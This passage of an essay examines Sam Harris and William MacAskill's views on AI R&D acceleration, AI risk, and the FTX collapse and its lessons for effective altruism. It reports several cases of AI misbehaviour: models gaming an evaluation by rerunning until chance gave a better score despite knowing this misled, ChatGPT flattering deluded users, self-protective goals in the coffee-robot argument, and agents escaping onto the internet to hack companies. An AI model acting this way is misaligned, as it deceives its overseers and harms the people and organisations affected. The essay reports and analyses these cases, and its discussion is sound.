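It had not done so by that autumn. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two leading models could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better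 by chance, although their reasoning showed awareness that this was misleading. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did not fully match the human method either. The experiment covers only one invention, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two other case studies.

A study from November suggests the opposite. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,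 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Both findings can be true if AI mainly speeds up research that people direct. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly but were weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. An AI that writes code and runs experiments could double the pace of research while people choose the questions and check the answers. MacAskill's explosion would require AI to do the choosing and checking too, which is the work it does worst.

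Forecasters disagree about how long this weakness will last. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Even a 20% chance is high enough to justify the preparations MacAskill wants.

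### Where Harris agrees

Harris has also come to expect AI sooner. In his TED talk he allowed 50 years for the sake of argument, but in 2026 he told MacAskill that, as far as he could tell, nobody talked about 50 years any more. In the 2025 Making Sense episode *Countdown to Superintelligence*, he interviewed Kokotajlo about alignment, deception by language models and the intelligence explosion. The published list of topics does not show how much of Kokotajlo's forecast Harris accepted.

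That September Harris spoke to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was one of the first people to make him worry about AI. In StationLM's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a transcript of the episode's free part, the guests give a reason, missing from Harris's 2016 argument, to expect an AI's goals to diverge from ours. Developers run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, strengthening whatever helps it predict the right word, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody knows what the individual numbers mean, and the model can behave in ways its developers tried to prevent. For example, ChatGPT encouraged people with delusions although OpenAI had told it to stop flattering users.

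Soares added that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid an oncoming bus, because it can't deliver the coffee if the bus destroys it. These arguments suggest that unintended goals are likely, but they don't establish that such goals will be lethal. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

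Harris did not say in the free part whether he shared his guests' expectation that superintelligence will kill everyone, but he agreed that companies are careless. Yudkowsky had spent years imagining how a laboratory would decide whether to let a powerful AI out of its box, and Harris observed that companies instead release a model to millions of people as soon as it seems useful. This counts against MacAskill's hope that people will hold back if they have not solved alignment, as do events in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies.

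Harris and MacAskill differ more over the welfare of AI systems. In March 2026 Harris was agnostic about whether digital minds could suffer, but he feared that asking people to care about the feelings of Nvidia's chips would put them off ethics altogether. MacAskill replied that some groups should consider how ideas will sound, while others should try to find out what is true. He gave the example of the early Quakers, who called slavery immoral when their contemporaries thought the idea laughable. The example shows that an idea that sounds absurd can be right, but many such ideas are wrong.

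## What Harris concluded from the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known person to try earning to give, which means taking highly paid work to fund donations. He met MacAskill over lunch in 2012, went to work for the trading firm Jane Street, and later set up two cryptocurrency companies: Alameda Research, which traded on its own account, and FTX, an exchange where other people traded. By the end of 2021 FTX was valued at $40 billion, and Bankman-Fried said he would give away nearly everything he had. Harris interviewed him that December as a prime example of earning to give.

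FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX did not have the money because Alameda had been using it. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

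An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. The government's reply was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

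Most customers have since got back what their holdings were worth when FTX collapsed. FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of repayments, of about $900 million, for the end of July. That brought the total to 105% of the customer claims it had accepted, though it still disputes some others. Claims are valued at prices from 11 November 2022, so a customer whose coins were worth $10,000 that day gets $10,500, however much the coins have risen since.

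When MacAskill told Harris in 2024 that customers would get this money, Harris said it made Bankman-Fried very different from Bernie Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme for years. Harris also thought Bankman-Fried's 25-year prison sentence was too long. The sentencing judge had refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for whatever customers might recover.

### Blaming the principles or the people

Harris recorded "The Fall of Sam Bankman-Fried" within days of the collapse. He had gone back to his December interview with Bankman-Fried and still heard nothing insincere, which made him doubt his judgement of people he knows only from a podcast. But the affair did not change his commitment to the principles of effective altruism. He argued that nobody concludes science is worthless when a scientist fakes data.

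The comparison works well if Bankman-Fried was a cynic. Someone who fakes data breaks the rules of science, and someone who only pretends to care about doing good breaks the rules of effective altruism. It works less well if he took wild risks to do as much good as possible, since he would have been following those rules, or at least a crude version of them. Harris could not know in November 2022 which was true.

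Harris had never much liked the effective altruism community. He called it cult-like and too online, so he kept to its edges, although he gave a lot of money to the charities it recommends. MacAskill replied in 2024 that the loudest people on the internet give a false impression of it. Giving What We Can then had over 9,000 members, most of them leading fairly ordinary lives. Nothing Bankman-Fried did made their donations less useful.

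That is true, but besides holding principles, a community decides whom to trust and promote. MacAskill said that when FTX collapsed, he thought the movement had about a 20% chance of dying. Its main organisations have since replaced most of their leaders, and MacAskill has left their boards, partly because he thinks power in the movement should be less centralised. Those changes make sense only if something besides one man's character had gone wrong.

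Harris also defended consequentialism, arguing that anyone who rejects it because of the harm Bankman-Fried did is judging it by its consequences, and so has already accepted it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks consequences don't matter, but it does not answer someone who thinks that people cause more harm by weighing up each act than by keeping to firm rules.

Suppose 100 executives each conclude that a particular fraud would do more good than harm, and 90 of them are wrong because they are overconfident or stand to gain. If a mistaken fraud does as much harm as a successful one does good, a flat rule against fraud has much better results than trusting their judgement, even though it forbids ten frauds that would have helped. Someone who argues this way can judge rules by their consequences while rejecting consequentialism as a way of making daily decisions, and Harris's defence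 does not refute that position.

MacAskill holds a similar view, which he traces to John Stuart Mill. He also found evidence that accepting it is not enough. Years before FTX, someone in a Facebook group shared an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a convinced consequentialist should not let the ends justify the means, because people calculate consequences badly. Bankman-Fried asked why anyone would share something so obvious.

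A different objection is that the deposits belonged to the customers, so using them would have been wrong even if every investment had paid off. The appeals court reasoned similarly about the law. Bankman-Fried had wanted to show the jury that his investments were sound. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the judges held he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

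### Cynicism, a bad bet or hubris

In their April 2024 conversation, Harris offered MacAskill two explanations for Bankman-Fried's conduct. Either he was a cynic who wanted wealth and fame and used effective altruism as cover, or he meant well and made reckless bets with other people's money because he thought they would do the most good. MacAskill accepted neither explanation and blamed hubris, saying that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had barely thought about what they were doing.

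Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried was cynical. Soon after the collapse, he seemed to admit in messages to a journalist that his talk of ethics was for show. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on property and political donations while assuring them it was safe. FTX also advertised an insurance fund whose size, according to trial evidence, came from a random number generator.

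MacAskill thought the messages referred to ordinary corporate public relations, and Harris had not found them conclusive. MacAskill also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had worried about factory farming since his student days, years before he had anything to gain from it. A con man would also have been unlikely to court regulators or let the financial writer Michael Lewis follow him around, but this is weaker evidence than the early concern for animals, because respectability and good press are useful to a fraudster too.

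The bet was so bad that it is hard to explain as well-meant. Alameda put $5.5 billion into stakes in private companies, which it could not sell quickly if customers wanted their deposits back. FTX was already making money, so even someone who cared only about dollars and did not mind risk would have seen that the bet put the whole company at risk for little gain. MacAskill had feared at first that the trial would turn up a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but he knew of nothing like that.

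His own explanation fits the chaos inside the companies. In June 2022 their leaders feared that Alameda owed FTX $16 billion, then were relieved to find that a software error had doubled the figure and the debt was $8 billion. Customers had been able to pay FTX by sending money to Alameda. Alameda was supposed to pass the money on but had not, and both companies had been counting it as their own. Banks sometimes had to call to tell them about accounts holding hundreds of millions of dollars.

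MacAskill drew on *Why They Do It* by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes interviewed many white-collar criminals and found that few had weighed up what they were doing. In one case, a former head of the consultancy McKinsey rang a friend 23 seconds after leaving a call with the Goldman Sachs board and illegally told him what he had heard.

Inattention can explain how the hole appeared, but not what the leaders did once they knew about it. MacAskill agreed that they committed fraud from June 2022 onwards. There is also evidence of earlier deliberate decisions. On the movement's online forum, readers of *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (AnonymousTurtle, 2024), a post linking to the episode, discussed testimony by Gary Wang, one of Bankman-Fried's colleagues. Wang said Bankman-Fried had asked him to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw unlimited funds.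 Another colleague, Nishad Singh, testified that he first thought Alameda's special treatment protected customers, because it helped Alameda support trading on the exchange. The change may have had an innocent purpose, but it was still deliberate.

One of those readers, JWS, added that ideas can lead to a reckless attitude just as they can lead to a calculation. MacAskill's explanation therefore doesn't clear effective altruism of blame. Someone who has spent ten years thinking about how to do the most good, and has won bet after bet against sceptics, may stop worrying about the downside without working out a probability.

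Before the collapse, Harris had one doubt about Bankman-Fried, who had given away well over $100 million but had a fortune of about $30 billion. Harris compared this to someone with $30 million giving $100,000, called it a rounding error, and said he grows suspicious when very rich people put off their giving. MacAskill answered that the fortune was almost entirely FTX shares, which Bankman-Fried could not easily sell, and that critics thought Bankman-Fried's foundation was growing too fast.

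That would be a good answer for an honest founder. But faster giving would not have been a sign of honesty here, because a company misusing its customers' deposits could have given those away too.

### Why a good bet can end in ruin

Harris also suspected that Bankman-Fried took expected value too literally. He gave the example of a coin toss that wins $1 million on one side and loses $100,000 on the other. The expected gain per toss is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000, or $450,000, so a person who looks only at expected value should keep tossing. But half the people who start with $100,000 lose everything on the first toss.

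In this example, almost all the risk of going broke comes from that toss. Someone who wins it has $1.1 million and can afford ten losses in a row, so the chance of ever going broke after that is about 1 in 2,000. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars to spare should probably play.

Double-or-nothing is much worse, because the player stakes everything each time. If the chance of winning is 51%, each round multiplies the money by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average, but also makes ruin more likely. After ten rounds, the expected multiple is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, while the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. Out of 1,000 players, roughly one ends up with 1,024 times the original sum and the rest have nothing.

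A player could avoid this by staking only 2% of their current money each round. The expected multiple after ten rounds falls to about 1.004, but even ten straight losses leave 82% of the starting amount.

According to JWS, Bankman-Fried told Tyler Cowen in a 2022 interview that he would keep accepting such bets forever. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried was willing to stake the whole world on a bet with a slightly positive expected value. Few people who care about doing good would agree, because if the bet were lost, nobody would be left to try again.

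These remarks show an extraordinary appetite for risk, but they don't prove that Bankman-Fried saw FTX as a gamble of this kind. MacAskill thought the company's leaders did not believe it was in serious danger. In September 2022, he asked Singh whether anything was wrong, and Singh said no. After pleading guilty, Singh told the government that he had still expected FTX to last for years. Either way, Bankman-Fried was risking his customers' money without their consent.

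### Did longtermism encourage the fraud?

Harris asked MacAskill whether longtermism was part of the problem. If a decision might affect trillions of future lives, many harmful acts can look justified.

MacAskill gave three reasons for not blaming longtermism for the fraud. First, he did not think a calculation had caused it. Second, people can find an enormous cause without considering the far future, since hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty and farmers keep tens of billions of animals in terrible conditions. Third, people on the fringes of the animal movement have used violence for what they saw as the greater good.

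His third reason is that longtermist donors should take less risk with their money than people who give to global health. A second million dollars does less for its owner than the first, so people are right to be cautious with their own money. Donors to a charity that buys bed nets have less reason for caution, because the charity can use the billionth dollar almost as well as the first. Longtermist projects run out of good uses for money much sooner.

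These points show that the fraud did not require longtermism, but longtermism may still have contributed. By 2022 the Future Fund, the part of Bankman-Fried's foundation that MacAskill advised, focused on reducing existential risks. The argument about bed nets also assumes a donor who accepts that extra resources become less useful. Someone willing to bet the world on a slightly favourable coin flip seems to value a second world as much as the first.

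MacAskill suggested some indirect influences in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). One is moral licensing, a finding in psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad, though he was unsure how well it replicates. Any good cause could have this effect, including animal welfare, Bankman-Fried's main concern for most of those years. The evidence points to a general habit of maximising without enough fear of loss, and only weakly to longtermism.

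### Missed warnings

JWS described the reaction to the 2024 episode on Harris's subreddit as overwhelmingly negative, with many people accusing Harris and MacAskill of still falling for Bankman-Fried or of doing his public relations. Stuart Buck, another forum reader, wanted Harris to be more aggressive, "as in, some level above zero". He asked why the luxury in the Bahamas had not made MacAskill suspicious, and why MacAskill had tried to help Bankman-Fried put billions into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.

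Harris never raised Twitter. MacAskill said he had asked Singh why the apartment in the Bahamas was so nice. Singh told him the island had little mid-priced property and that they hoped to move somewhere plainer. MacAskill still wonders whether Singh was lying to him or was a fool.

Harris criticized Bankman-Fried's character more sharply. He thought Bankman-Fried showed insane arrogance by playing video games while asking investors for hundreds of millions of dollars. Bankman-Fried had also told Lewis that he did not know what people meant by love, which Harris called an enormous red flag. MacAskill said he had not noticed this at the time because he often meets people who show little emotion. A reader called samuel thought the whole community had become used to such signs.

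Journalists reported after the collapse that former colleagues had warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Harris did not ask about this, but Greenberg did two weeks later. MacAskill said that in Alameda's early days several people had told Bankman-Fried that he had to leave or they would. They called him reckless and uninterested in management. MacAskill was mostly in touch with those who left, took no side, and assumed that Alameda would fail.

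When it succeeded instead, he said, the people he knew from that group decided that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. Responding to a claim that he had threatened someone who left, MacAskill told Greenberg that he had contacted the person. He said they had once had a tense conversation about something else, and the person did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

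On Clearer Thinking, MacAskill also listed the signs he might have caught. In mid-2022 Bankman-Fried wanted to give less than planned, though still about $100 million over the next year, and that September MacAskill learned that FTX was seeking money from Saudi Arabia. Both were weak signals during a slump in cryptocurrency. Professional investors who had put their own money into FTX also missed the fraud, so it is hard to blame MacAskill for not detecting it.

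MacAskill is easier to criticise for lending Bankman-Fried his reputation. Bankman-Fried's former partners called him reckless, which was reason enough to keep a distance, even without proof of fraud. MacAskill and others took Alameda's later profits as evidence that the complaints were wrong, but a reckless trader can make a lot of money for a while. He now says that Alameda should have failed at the start, and that its success corrupted Bankman-Fried.

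### Harris's criticisms in 2026

When MacAskill returned in March 2026, Harris had moved on to what effective altruists choose to fund. He worried that they favour results they can measure and miss larger opportunities in politics and the media. He gave the example of podcasters, including Joe Rogan, who interviewed Donald Trump for hours before the 2024 election without asking a sceptical question. Trump won by about 1.5 percentage points, and his administration then cut foreign aid. Harris said that even if a published forecast of the resulting deaths is ten times too high, 1.4 million people will die. He suggested, according to StationLM's transcript, that preventing this might have mattered more than "anything that's on GiveWell's website".

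Effective altruists already assess such cases by calculating expected value. If a project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 1.4 million deaths, it would save 1,400 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, the price of the best health charities, it would be worth funding at up to $7 million. But if the real chance was 1 in 10,000, the limit drops to $700,000, and nobody can run a trial to find out which figure is right. Harris also chose his example after the election, when it was easier to see what might have mattered, and admitted that it was not the most realistic target for philanthropy.

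He overstates the bias somewhat. No trial can measure whether a donation has prevented an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, yet effective altruists spend heavily on both. They have also changed what companies do. MacAskill told Harris that campaigns costing tens of millions of dollars had persuaded retailers and restaurants to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, and that the companies had kept 92% of those promises. But a campaign against Trump would divide donors along party lines in a way that a campaign about hens does not.

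Harris's other complaint was that some of the movement's concerns drive people away. He mentioned a philosopher who argued that the treatment of shrimp might be humanity's worst atrocity because there are so many shrimp, and vegans who want to protect rabbits from foxes. He feared that people who hear such things conclude that the philosophers have gone mad, and go back to caring only about their families and friends. He worried that concern for digital minds would have the same effect.

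MacAskill was not convinced by the argument about shrimp either. But he defended the people who make such arguments, whom he calls "moral weirdos", and counted the early Quakers among them. Besides opposing slavery, the Quakers were pacifists, and many were vegetarians. If the shrimp argument put some people off, MacAskill was happy for them to give effectively and ignore the rest of the movement.

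That is a reasonable division of labour, though it is hard to maintain when anyone can read the strangest arguments online. The movement is not shrinking. MacAskill estimated that donations to effective charities had grown by about 50% over the previous year, to nearly $2 billion, and that membership of Giving What We Can was growing by 20% to 30% a year. Those figures do not include the people Harris worries about, who never joined because the arguments about shrimp put them off.
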